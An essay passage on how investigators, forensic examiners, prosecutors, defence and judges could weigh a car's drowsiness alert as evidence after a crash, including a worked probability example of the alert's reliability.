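In the drowsiness case, the investigator should try to form her own view before she reads the car's log. She lists the possible causes of the crash and what would reveal each one, then arranges a brake inspection, an alcohol test and a search of the driver's phone records if the law allows it. A colleague extracts the log and keeps it until she has finished. Reading the log later does little harm, because a copied log will not change, while alcohol leaves the blood and rain washes away skid marks. If the driver mentions the alert at the roadside, the investigator records when she heard about it.

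After reading the log, she writes down whether it changed her view and why. If she wants to arrest the driver for driving while tired, she also records on the form what else suggests that he was tired. A night shift or a video of the car drifting for several miles would be useful. The alert would not count, and neither would a witness who says the driver "must have been tired" after hearing about the alert.

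The forensic examiner receives the device and a narrow question, such as whether an alert sounded and what the car recorded around that time. She doesn't need to know that the driver admitted sleeping badly. Before opening the log, she writes down what she would expect to find if he was drowsy and what she would expect if he had swerved to avoid an animal. A second examiner repeats the work without seeing her conclusion.

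Neither can redo the car's assessment, so someone has to test the system itself. Suppose testers take the same model on 100 drives with tired drivers and 100 with rested ones, and it sounds an alert on 60 of the tired drives and five of the rested ones. An alert is then twelve times as likely with a tired driver. If the other evidence suggested a 10 per cent chance that this driver was tired, the alert would raise it to about 57 per cent. That might justify further investigation, but it is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. Testers could also give examiners and prosecutors the logs of the five false alerts, as planted errors, to find out how many question them.

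The prosecutor writes reasons for charging the driver, including why the brakes or the road do not explain the crash. This matters especially when a summary penalty order could end the case without a trial, because nobody else may look at the evidence. Limiting how many such orders one prosecutor signs in a day would make the reasons more likely to reflect real thought.

The car did not keep the original measurements, so the defence can't rerun the assessment with them, but it can ask for new ones. The driver could take the same car out when he is well rested, with an independent observer and the software version from the day of the crash. If the alert sounds anyway, the original alert is weak evidence that he was tired. The observer has to make sure that he doesn't slump in his seat on purpose. A drive without an alert would prove little, because it would not reproduce the road or the hour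 of the crash.

If the judge admits the alert, jurors should first hear the evidence about the road, the car and the driver's day. The judge should then explain how often the system sounded for rested drivers, that it also reacts to sudden steering, and that it kept no record of most of its measurements. Jurors also need to know that even a false alert may have given the driver a reason to stop. A judge who decides without a jury can be asked to do more, such as explain in writing how much the alert contributed to the verdict.

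These steps would help a driver whom the car had wrongly classed as drowsy, but they would do little for one who really was exhausted after a night shift and was driving a sick child to hospital. Every check would confirm the alert, so he would need mercy from someone with the power to grant it. The examiner should not be told about the child, but the case manager must make sure that the prosecutor and the judge are.
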